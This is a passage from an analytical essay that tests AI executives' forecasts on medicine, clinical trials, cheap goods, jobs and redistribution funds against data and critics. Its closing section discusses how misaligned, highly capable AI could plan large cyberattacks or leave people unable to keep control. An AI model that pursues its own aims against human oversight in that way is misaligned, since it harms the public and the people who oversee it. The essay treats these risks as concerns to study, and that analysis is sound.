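- reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases of cancer
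- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, though existing damage may be very hard to reverse
- prevention of most genetic disease through embryo screening, and cures for most people who already have one
- better treatments for diabetes, heart disease and most other illnesses
- far more control over weight, appearance and reproduction
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years

He supports several of these predictions by extending past trends. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so he says human scientists are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take about 148 years. Even if a full century of progress happened in a decade, it would fall short of his 95% figure unless progress against cancer sped up more than progress in general. The trend also covers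 only deaths, so it gives little support to his prediction about new cases.

The trend behind the lifespan prediction is weaker still. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, and Amodei argues that doubling it again would continue the pattern. But as he acknowledges, most of the earlier gain came from preventing premature deaths, mainly in childhood. Saving a baby from an infection raises the average a lot without helping anyone live past 100, whereas reaching 150 would require slowing aging. He thinks smooth trends often continue even as their causes change. He also offers evidence that is encouraging but comes from other species. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, he says, and some turtles live for 200 years.

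Amodei concedes in a footnote that his prediction of 150-year lifespans would be hard to confirm within the decade, since even a 75-year-old would need another 75 years to reach that age. He hopes for reliable biological markers of aging, which would let researchers see within months or years whether a treatment was working.

He also guesses that most mental illness could be cured, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. He expects help from new drugs, better tools for measuring and controlling neurons, AI coaching, and research on AI itself. Researchers studying the inner workings of artificial neural networks have found one mechanism that neuroscientists later found in the brains of mice. He is less sure about conditions such as psychopathy, which may come from differences in the brain's structure. In neuroscience, he worked on probes for studying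 small groups of neurons, and he says he is not an expert on psychiatric disease.

### Objections from the laboratory

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, replied to the essay within a month in *Levers for Biological Progress*. He shares Amodei's hopes but thinks Amodei passes too quickly over the tools that biologists need first. Many of today's bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

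Biologists also can't predict the results of fairly simple experiments. If they move a plant gene into a bacterium, they have to wait and see whether the bacterium makes a working protein. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% died as newborns while the rest survived and seemed normal. McCarty hopes scientists will one day build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many laboratory experiments, but they would first need far better measurements of real cells.

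He suggests several ways to speed up the work. A bacterium from a salt marsh doubles every 9.4 minutes, while *E. coli*, the usual laboratory species, takes about 20. Switching to it would make growing bacteria about twice as fast, which is useful but far short of tenfold. Cheaper DNA could help more, since it would let biologists run more experiments at once. Its price fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020.

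McCarty also doubts that biologists have enough good data to train a superintelligence for their field. This objection is strong against specialized models but weaker against Amodei's virtual biologist, which would collect its own data as human scientists do. The virtual biologist would still have to wait for experiments, and somebody would have to carry them out. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish to detect the contamination.

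An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, makes a similar case about cancer. AlphaFold succeeded because DeepMind could train it on a huge public collection of protein structures in a standard format, and scientists already knew how to check its answers. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and no comparable collection exists for them. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has written that researchers in his field have a lot of data but don't know how to clean it up, or whether anyone can. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies aging, says robots still struggle with laboratory work because engineers can't reproduce the human hand.

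The article also says that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch a tumor cell change. But McCarty describes newer methods that sample a living cell's RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from its genes, without killing the cell. Amodei expects AI to produce this sort of measurement tool much faster.

Some cures can be found without a complete understanding of the cell. Dattani and Trefethen give the example of the malaria drug artemisinin, which the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou isolated from sweet wormwood after searching more than 2,000 traditional recipes and testing dozens of them. Trefethen thinks AI could be good at finding such leads and new uses for existing drugs. Dattani agrees that discovery is one of the more promising areas for AI, but points out that researchers would still have to test each lead in cells, animals and people, and that only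 a fraction would work.

### How long clinical trials have to take

Amodei's timetable depends on getting treatments through clinical trials quickly. He blames part of the delay on bureaucracy, but says much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because they worked so well, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He expects good AI-designed drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

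Statistical theory supports Amodei's claim that more effective drugs can be tested in smaller trials. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a benefit twice as large takes about a quarter as many patients. However, a trial with few patients can still take a long time.

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development and co-founded a project to make trials more efficient, addressed this point after Amodei repeated the one-year figure in a 2026 interview. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, she argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But someone still has to recruit the patients, give them the drug and wait for the results. Proving that a treatment for aging works could take decades.

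Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good rat model of the disease, and nearly 84% of late-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Despite these advantages, only two new drugs are in late-stage trials. Even with a promising drug, researchers have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to show that it prevents fractures, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

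A defender of Amodei could answer that even successful osteoporosis drugs prevent only some fractures. Suppose 3% of untreated patients break a bone each year, and a one-year trial includes 500 treated and 500 untreated patients. If the drug prevents a third of fractures, about 15 untreated patients and 10 treated patients will break a bone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it prevents all of them, the numbers will be about 15 and zero, which is almost impossible to explain by chance. A much better drug could therefore shorten this trial from years to one year.

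Safety is harder to establish quickly. If a side effect affects one patient in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 treated patients will have it. Testing more people would help, but not if the side effect takes five years to appear. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for severe diseases that progress fast, where patients may reasonably accept unknown risks, and weakest for drugs that healthy people would take for decades, including any that slow aging.

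Some readers of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's article, thought she had underestimated the AI Amodei has in mind. One suggested that AI smarter than the best researchers might invent much faster ways to test drugs, such as lab-grown organs or accurate simulations. If these predicted the effects on people with 99% certainty, the reader wrote, trials might take only "a couple years". Another reader doubted that the mathematician John von Neumann would have discovered more drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The first replied that von Neumann helped to develop the computer, which has since contributed to countless drugs. This is a fair point about what intelligence can do, but computers took decades to make that contribution, and Amodei allows only one decade.

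Amodei's timetable depends heavily on how long discoveries take to become treatments. Suppose AI produces ten major discoveries a year for ten years, and each becomes a treatment after a fixed delay. If the delay is one year, 90 treatments reach patients by the end of the decade. If it is seven years, 30 do, and none arrive in the first five years. Biologists could therefore make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade, but patients would wait years longer for most of the benefits.

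Amodei and Teslo agree that reform would help. According to Transformer, he wants regulators to fast-track drugs that seem to work extremely well, while she wants more and faster early trials, partly because AI needs data from people to design better drugs. Teslo recommends the Australian system, in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

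Researchers could also save years by measuring an early sign of benefit, such as bone density, instead of waiting for fractures. But qualifying bone density as a measure for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mainly because the data were scattered among companies and nobody had much incentive to pay for the work. One of the Asimov Press readers worried that companies would choose measures that make weak drugs look good. Teslo was willing to accept some less effective drugs if patients got more drugs overall.

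Some useful drugs might never reach patients. Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, cites Emilia Javorsky's argument that markets often hold medicine back more than science does. Doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so companies can't sell many of them. Even a brilliant AI could design a drug that no company wants to make, which is a problem for Amodei's prediction about infectious disease.

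### AI-designed drugs so far

Amodei said in June 2026 that powerful AI was probably still a year or two away, so today's drugs can't test his prediction. But they can show how total development time changes when AI speeds up only drug design.

According to Transformer, no drug that its makers described as discovered by AI was on the market in the summer of 2026. Amodei said around the same time that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. Insilico Medicine has come closer than most with rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. The trial that Shimabukuro (2026) describes had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. A trial like this can give early signs that a drug works but is too short to show whether patients live longer.

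Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, had no drug in clinical trials as of January 2026. The head of research at Novartis, one of its partners, said nobody could bypass human safety trials.

Drug design may be getting much faster. In 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it said could help researchers design drugs ten times as fast. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) that a tenfold gain across the whole process would shorten it from 10–15 years to little more than one. But they expect testing and approval to limit the speed. If design and laboratory work take five years out of twelve, doing them ten times as fast saves four and a half years, which makes the whole process only 1.6 times as fast.

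They want regulators to ask for evidence only where real uncertainty remains. A near copy of an existing biological drug may not need a new trial to show that it works, because laboratory tests can show how closely it matches the original. A drug that attacks Alzheimer's in a completely new way would need a full trial, even if an AI predicted with high confidence that it would work. This approach would speed up near copies most, but nearly everything on Amodei's list depends on drugs that work in new ways.

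The industry's recent record also suggests that having more drug candidates isn't enough. The number of candidates has roughly doubled over the past decade while US approvals have stayed at around 50 a year, according to the investment firm a16z's *Uneven Frontiers*. Amodei could reply that the extra candidates were no better than the old ones, and that he is predicting better drugs as well as more of them.

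AI may shorten some of the trial process too. A Tufts University analysis of cancer trials, which Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) covered in August, found that AI tools could save months of work on recruiting and monitoring patients and interpreting the data. That saving would matter much more in a trial lasting a year and a half than in one that has to follow its patients for five years.

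## Altman's argument for general abundance, and who would receive it

Amodei argues his case for medicine one obstacle at a time, while Altman makes a much broader claim in far fewer steps. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he says intelligence and energy are the two things that have long limited human progress, and he expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With plenty of both, and good governance, he argues that people could in theory have anything else.

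Altman has made versions of this argument since 2021, before ChatGPT was released. His account of how goods become cheap has barely changed, but he has changed his mind several times about what everyone should receive.

### How cheap intelligence would make other things cheap

Altman (2021) first argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* that cheaper labor should make goods cheaper, because labor drives costs at many levels of the supply chain. His main example is a house that robots build on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on the site. The house would cost little more than the rent for the robots, and that rent would fall too if other robots made them.

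Altman asked readers to imagine the price of everything from housing to education halving every two years for decades. At that rate, something that costs $100,000 today would cost about $3,100 in ten years and less than $100 in twenty.

In *The Intelligence Age*, three years later, Altman warned that if people don't build enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that countries fight over and that mostly serves the rich. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he joins the two ideas, arguing that once machines build the datacenters, the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity.

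The reasoning is that an AI company pays for chips, buildings, staff and power, and automation could reduce all of these costs except power. Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity powers about 29,000 queries. An agent that works on a program for hours uses far more electricity than an average query, so this figure is little help in estimating the price of replacing an engineer.

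A low cost also doesn't guarantee a low price. Companies have to recover what they spent on training, and they charge close to cost only when customers can easily switch to a competitor. Altman ends the essay by promising "intelligence too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised the same for electricity in 1954, but households still pay for the amount they use.

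Even if intelligence were free, most physical goods would be only somewhat cheaper. If design, paperwork and management made up 20% of the price of a house and AI did them for free, the house would cost 20% less. Any further saving would have to come from robots, so Altman's argument depends on robots building more robots after people have made the first million.

How quickly that would work depends on how long the robots take to double in number. If they take a year, a million robots become a billion in ten years. If they take five years, there are four million after ten years and a billion after fifty. Altman doesn't give a doubling time, though his timetable for cheap goods depends on it.

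In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman proposed a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He wrote that 10 gigawatts might let AI find a cure for cancer or provide a tutor for every student on earth, and that nobody wants to choose between the two. He didn't explain how he arrived at either estimate.

A gigawatt a week is 52 gigawatts a year, or about 4% of all the generating capacity in the United States, which OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts at 1,251 gigawatts. The same document says China added 429 gigawatts in 2024, more than eight a week. So a large country can build power plants fast enough, but China's figure covers only electricity, and Altman's factory would also have to fill the datacenters with chips. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company promised in January 2025 to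 secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, an amount Altman's factory would produce in ten weeks.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was also using "abundance" in a narrower sense. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar defines it as intelligence that keeps getting more capable, more affordable and more valuable to its users. She reports that the company had just cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and that another model had helped its engineers cut the cost of running its models by 20%. These figures are good evidence for the first step in Altman's argument, that AI gets cheaper and helps make itself cheaper, but they don't bear on the later steps, in which cheap AI leads to cheap houses.

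### What would stay scarce

In *Three Observations*, Altman predicts that many goods will become far cheaper, but that land, luxuries and a few other naturally scarce things could go up in price by an even larger margin. People who spend less on everything else have more money to bid for things whose supply can't grow.

His house example avoids this problem because the buyer already owns the land. Suppose instead that a home costs $400,000, of which $150,000 is for the land. Robots cut the cost of the building by 90%, from $250,000 to $25,000, and richer buyers bid the land up to $300,000. The home now costs $325,000, only 19% less than before. Where land makes up most of the price, the total could easily rise. Landowners gain either way, so land is one of the main ways abundance could widen the gap between people who have property and people who don't.

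Permission to build is also scarce. A city that forbids new apartments will have expensive housing no matter how cheap robots are. Altman's phrase "good governance" covers this, but he mentions it only in parentheses, and achieving it would take a lot of political work.

Status is scarce because no amount of production can put everyone in the top tenth of anything. Places at the most admired schools will still be hard to get even if every child has a superb AI tutor. Other people's time may also stay scarce. Altman says people are "hard-wired" to care about one another and don't care much about machines. If he is right, hiring a human nurse or musician would remain expensive compared with buying goods that machines make. Nurses would benefit from that high price, which patients who want a human nurse would have to pay.

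### Could poor countries grow by 20% a year?

Altman says little about how abundance would reach poor countries, while Amodei says much more. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei puts income per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched only countries that are already rich. He is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because corruption, weak institutions and other human constraints affect growth more.

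His "dream scenario" is that developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of this growth would come from better economic decisions, perhaps with AI advising finance ministers and central bankers, and half from new technology spreading by itself, as cell phones did in Africa. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per head to China's level at the time of writing in five to ten years. He doesn't give China's figure, which was roughly $13,000.

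With income *Y* now and growth rate *g*, income after *t* years is *Y* · (1 + *g*)ᵗ. If the population grows at rate *n*, income per head is *Y* · ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *n*))ᵗ. Starting from $2,000, the results are:

| Scenario | Income per head after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% growth, population constant | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% growth, population growing 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |
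| 10% growth, population growing 2.5% a year | $2,800 | $4,100 |

Ten years of 20% growth would therefore come close to Amodei's target only if he means growth per head. But he writes of GDP growth, which normally means growth in total output. In that case, Africans would reach about three-quarters of China's current income after ten years and would need nearly twelve to match it. Five years, the low end of his range, is too short on either reading, because reaching $13,000 by then would take growth of about 45% a year per head.

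He also says the same growth would raise much of the rest of the developing world above current American income. To reach $75,000 in ten years at 20% annual growth, a country must start at about $12,100, which is close to where China is now. A country that starts at $5,000 would reach $31,000, which would be a great improvement but less than half of what he describes.

The 20% growth rate is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Amodei's precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year for decades. He attributes this growth to good decisions by planners, then adds another 10% for technology. But those countries were also importing foreign machines and methods, so technology already accounted for much of their 10%. Adding another 10% for it probably counts some of the same growth twice.

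AI could also prevent poor countries from developing the way East Asia did. Governments there promoted exports, and the region's factories competed partly through low wages. If robots make goods cheaply anywhere, poor countries lose that advantage. Amodei acknowledges that automation creates difficulties for countries that haven't industrialized yet, and leaves the solution to economists and policymakers.

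RAND researchers have modelled a future in which AI agents act on their own but don't reach general intelligence. In their simulations, the economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than if AI remains only a tool. They present this as a stylized scenario, not a forecast. Amodei is writing about much stronger AI, but the growth he describes would require an effect several times as large, in places with less electricity and weaker governments. He calls it a dream scenario, something to aim for that won't happen by default.

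He is more hopeful about health. He thinks perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, since public health campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. But he worries that some people will refuse the new technologies, as some refuse vaccines, and fall further behind. He doesn't think it would be ethical to force them.

### What happens to jobs

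The automation that makes goods cheap also threatens the income people would use to buy them. Altman acknowledged this in a 2021 essay, writing that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero, that power would shift from labor to capital, and that most people would end up worse off than today if policy didn't adapt. In *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show about that essay, Ezra Klein said in his introduction that destroying jobs is a big part of how everything gets cheaper. He said that whether the result is a utopia or "a feudal dystopia" depends on politics.

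Cheaper goods help workers only if prices fall faster than wages. If prices fall by 90% and a worker's wage falls by 95%, the worker can buy half as much as before. Someone who lives on dividends gains from the same price cuts without losing any wages.

Altman is calmer about job losses in his later essays. In *The Intelligence Age*, he writes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear but says people will find new things to do and want, as they did after the industrial revolution. He adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the amount of work is fixed, but a weaker reply to the worry he raised in 2021. New jobs appeared after the industrial revolution partly because machines still needed people, whereas the robots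 Altman describes would run the whole supply chain.

Amodei expects a harder transition. In 2025 he began warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and he repeated the warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The newsletter post *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* contrasts his forecast of 20% unemployment with Altman's appeal to history. Its writer had some sympathy for Altman's view, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity, but he noted that economic data, business adoption and financial markets showed no sign of such a short timetable. Slow adoption would give workers more time to adjust, but it would also delay the abundance.

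In 2024 Amodei explained why jobs might survive for a while. He argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people become much more productive at the remaining 10%, and that 10% grows until it employs almost everyone. Taken literally, this means one person can do the work of ten, so everyone keeps a job only if customers want ten times as much of the work. That might happen with software, but it won't happen with tax preparation, because people won't want to file ten times as many returns.

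Amodei also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialize. A firm with a limited supply of AI would use it where it helps most and hire people for the rest. This gives people something to do but doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If an AI can do a task for a dollar and a firm can get as much AI as it wants, nobody will pay a person much more than a dollar to do it. Amodei accepts that AI will eventually become so cheap and broadly effective that the argument no longer applies, and that the current economic system will then no longer make sense.

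Workers could lose bargaining power as well as wages. Employers bargain with workers because they need them, and a government that depends on people's work and taxes has a reason to listen to them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that democracy rests partly on this economic leverage. If it disappears, people would need to win their share through politics just when they have less to bargain with. This is a strong reason to set up any system of redistribution early, while most voters still have jobs.

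Altman shares at least part of the concern. In *Three Observations* he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. In March 2026 he said that capitalism had depended on some balance between the two, and that this changes if people can't outwork a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, but he didn't claim to know what to do about it (Fortune, 2026).

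Three months later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that automating everything would be both unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". In most workplaces, however, the owner decides that. A person needs money or a vote, as well as good judgment, before anyone has to act on their decisions.

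Amodei separates income from meaning and considers income the harder problem. He spends time on video games, swimming and talking to friends, none of which earns him money, and he doesn't mind that other people are better at them. He thinks most meaning comes from relationships. This may comfort people worried about purpose, but it assumes that someone has already found a way for them to pay for food and rent.

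### Who would get the money

Altman's most complete answer to who would receive the abundance is still his 2021 proposal for an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would give the fund 2.5% of their market value each year in new shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part of the shares and the cash.

American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double in a decade and that the tax itself would lower their value by 15%, which leaves $136 trillion. With 250 million adults,

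yearly payment = 0.025 × $136 trillion / 250 million ≈ $13,600

Altman estimated the payment at about $13,500. About half of that depends on the assumed doubling in values, since the same tax on 2021 values would pay only $6,800. He expected the money to buy far more by then because goods would be cheaper, though he said land would not be.

The plan deals with ownership as well as income. If a company issues 2.5% of its value in new shares every year, after about 27 years its original owners would hold half of it and the public would have received the other half. People could presumably sell these shares, so those short of money might end up owning little, but they would still receive the next year's payment. Altman wanted the law to stop anyone from selling or borrowing against future payments.

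The land tax fits Altman's theory particularly well. It falls on an asset that he expects to gain value because its supply is fixed, and landowners can't respond to the tax by producing less land. He takes the idea from the 19th-century economist Henry George, who argued that land gains value mostly from what the surrounding community does.

The timing is a serious weakness. The full tax would apply only once the American economy had grown by 50% after the law passed, and growth of that size took 13 years in the period before 2019. Altman thought AI would make growth much faster, but if jobs disappeared before the growth arrived, people would lose their wages while the payments were still small.

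By 2025 Altman was considering a different form of distribution, a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He suggested it in *Three Observations*, though he thought making AI as cheap as possible might achieve the same thing. *Abundant Intelligence* went further and suggested that access to AI might eventually be a human right.

A compute budget would be very useful to someone with a business idea or a sick relative, but it is a poor substitute for income. If intelligence becomes too cheap to meter, a grant of it would buy almost nothing scarce. A landlord who can already get all the AI he wants won't accept it as rent. One advantage over the American Equity Fund is that a compute budget would include people outside the United States. The fund is for American citizens, so a worker in Kenya who lost a job to an American AI would get nothing from it.

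OpenAI put out a longer list of proposals in April 2026. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is a 13-page paper in which the company admits that the gains could concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI". As The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* describes it, the paper includes:

- a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay returns directly to citizens
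- higher taxes on the largest capital gains, on sustained profits from AI, and possibly on automated labor
- trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, which would become permanent if productivity held up
- cash, training and unemployment benefits that start automatically when job losses pass a threshold
- a family benefit for people who care for others, and help for displaced workers who want jobs in care or education
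- free or low-cost access to AI, on the model of campaigns for literacy and electricity

The taxes address a potential loss of revenue. Payroll taxes fund much of the American safety net, so if income moves from wages to profits, the government would have less money just as more people need help. The shorter week would share the gains with people who still have jobs. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay raises hourly pay by 25%, and workers would have to produce 25% more per hour to keep output the same. That seems achievable in jobs where AI helps a lot, but an employer could also keep the long week and hire fewer people. The paper encourages employers to share their savings but doesn't propose requiring it.

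The fund is much vaguer than Altman's plan of five years earlier. OpenAI doesn't specify a tax rate, the fund's size or where its money would come from, and leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to start it. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that the ideas weren't wrong but weren't new either, and lacked real mechanisms to carry them out. Other critics questioned the company's motives. OpenAI called the paper a starting point, received more than 400 responses, and offered grants of up to $100,000 for research that develops the ideas.

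According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI could donate shares to the fund, and people in the industry estimated a stake of between 1% and 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much more. In June he introduced a bill to give Americans a 50% stake in the biggest AI companies, arguing that AI is built on the knowledge and work of millions of people (Fortune, 2026).

For every $1 trillion that the companies are worth, these stakes would come to the following amounts for each of 250 million adults, if the fund paid out 4% of its value a year:

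| Public stake | Value per adult | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 | $1.60 |
| 5% | $200 | $8 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $80 |

Even if AI companies were together worth $10 trillion, a 5% stake would pay each adult $80 a year. To pay the $13,500 that Altman promised in 2021, the fund would need about $84 trillion. A small stake in a few AI companies therefore can't replace anyone's wages unless those companies become worth more than the whole stock market was in 2021. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* similarly complains that 5% is either a promise built on hype or far too little to cover the damage.

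A writer at Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, and says the government could instead expand unemployment insurance or try a universal basic income. The criticism is fair for a fund that holds only donated AI shares, but it applies less to the fund OpenAI describes, which would also invest in other firms. OpenAI also calls for stronger unemployment benefits in the paper.

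Public ownership doesn't guarantee that the public gets paid, either. Vice President JD Vance said in June that the White House would support the government owning stock in AI companies. But as a writer in Fortune (2026) points out, income from the government's existing shareholdings isn't set aside for any specific purpose. No current rule would direct it to people who had lost work to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* cites similar public funds in Norway and Alaska, and suggests that tax rates or dividends could adjust automatically when gains become concentrated or workers' share of income falls. An automatic rule would help with the bargaining problem, since workers wouldn't have to win the same political fight every year.

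Nicastro (2026) makes a libertarian objection in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*. He praises OpenAI for wanting health and retirement benefits that workers can keep when they change jobs, and for offering new businesses ready-made contracts and office support, but he opposes the taxes and the fund. He cites studies linking higher corporate taxes to less research and fewer patents, and argues that taxing capital gains discourages investment in startups. On this view, redistribution would slow the growth that is supposed to fund it.

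The concern about investment is reasonable, and Altman raised a version of it himself when he insisted that the company tax stay well below companies' average growth rate. The concern doesn't apply to the land tax. Nicastro also argues that the government can't be trusted with a fund, because state and local pension plans are $1.48 trillion short. Those plans promised fixed pensions and then set aside too little money. A fund that pays out only part of what it earns can't develop that kind of shortfall, though politicians could still raid it or invest it badly.

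In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular, and says rich people have an obligation to give away much of their money. He and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The pledge is generous, and unlike most of the proposals here, it could help people in poor countries without any government's agreement. But the donors choose who benefits, and the recipients have no right to the money.

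He doubts that a basic income would be more than a small part of the long-term answer. In 2024 he speculated that people could get their income from a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would distribute resources based on the systems' judgments about what deserves a reward. Those judgments would ultimately come from human values. He didn't endorse this idea, and said all such ideas had many possible problems.

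### Who would control the AI

In *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg criticizes people in the industry who want to automate all valuable work centrally and have humanity live on a dole. If everyone had a personal superintelligence, they would keep some power instead of depending on whoever distributes the payments.

Suleyman worries more about control, and wants limits on humanist superintelligence so that people can still direct it or shut it down. Such limits could make a medical system safer, but they don't determine who owns the system, what a hospital pays for it or which patients can use it. He and Zuckerberg address different questions, and a company could follow both of them while keeping nearly all the profit.

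Altman has moved closer to Zuckerberg's position. Altman and Pachocki say one of OpenAI's three main goals is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They argue that societies are fragile when power is concentrated and become more resilient and free when it is widely shared. In an October 2026 podcast interview titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman said the industry had done a poor job of explaining why the benefits of AI were worth the risks. He said people hear about a new industrial revolution and imagine having no job and no control over their lives.

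A personal AGI would only partly address that fear. If three companies run a billion assistants, each user can choose what to ask, but the companies decide what the assistants cost, what they refuse to do and who loses access. Competition would limit this power if people could switch easily, but switching would be harder once an assistant had spent ten years learning about its user.

A writer at The Decoder also objects to Altman's hope of "unlimited genius" for everyone, arguing that good ideas often fail because political and economic institutions resist them. People with equal access to intelligence can therefore still have very unequal power. For example, if a tenant and a landlord both had brilliant AI lawyers, the landlord would still own the building.

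Altman's best reply is his comparison of AI to the transistor in *Three Observations*. The transistor spread through the whole economy, and its gains went widely to the people who used it. Few people think about transistor companies today. If AI companies compete as hard as those companies did, most of the benefit could go to customers through lower prices, and it would matter less who owned the companies.

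Altman and Pachocki prefer the example of electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where it brought light, refrigeration and radio. They acknowledge that many of the benefits arrived unevenly. Private power companies found most farms too expensive to connect, and the majority got electricity only after the federal government began lending to rural cooperatives in the 1930s. Many of the farmers became part-owners of the cooperative that supplied their power.

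## How the same leaders argue for caution and slower progress

Altman and Amodei expect abundance from AI systems that outdo experts, work without supervision and run in millions of copies. The same abilities would make those systems dangerous if they had the wrong aims or served the wrong people. An AI that can direct a thousand laboratories can also plan cyberattacks on the same scale, and the attacks could easily come before the cures. Amodei explained in 2024 that cell biology, trials in patients and regulation all slow the development of a new drug. An attacker needs nobody's approval and can do a lot of harm through software alone.

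### Risk in the optimistic essays

Altman addresses danger briefly near the end of *The Gentle Singularity*. He suggests first aligning AI with what humanity collectively wants, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it.

Alignment needs to come before wide access, since giving everyone an AI that nobody can control would only spread the danger. But Altman offers no method for solving alignment, and he doesn't say what companies should do if they can build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

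Amodei handled risk differently in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes the world "if everything goes right". He later called it the dream of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks. His predictions about medicine and growth are therefore conditional, and they are not evidence that things will go right. Someone who expects alignment to fail can accept all of them.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about *Machines of Loving Grace*, but it is less fair because Amodei states his condition openly.

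The charge against Altman is mostly accurate. He says that people need to solve the safety issues, and he hedges many of his predictions. But the hedges are about how soon things will happen or how strange they will feel, and hardly ever about whether people will stay in charge. He expects people to adapt to almost anything, and thinks living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He doesn't make either prediction depend on solving alignment first.

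Mowshowitz himself argues that a bad outcome is the default, because once machines are smarter and more capable than people at everything, people have no obvious way to keep control. This is a good reason to worry, but the outcome also depends on what the machines would do with their advantage.

Mowshowitz also finds the plan contradictory. He asks how each user can be free to do as they like if every AI acts on what humanity collectively wants. Altman answers that users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" set by society. This removes the contradiction in principle but leaves the hard part of choosing the bounds to a public conversation, which Altman wants to start soon but doesn't start himself. Mowshowitz has some sympathy for Altman here, because a leader who names painful tradeoffs before anyone has to face them invites attacks from every side.

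Altman also relies on society to learn from its mistakes. People can recover from bad advice or a wave of scams and do better next time. Mowshowitz replies that people can't adapt to some changes, which he compares to decapitation.

### Fifty million geniuses

Amodei turned to the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the essay a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

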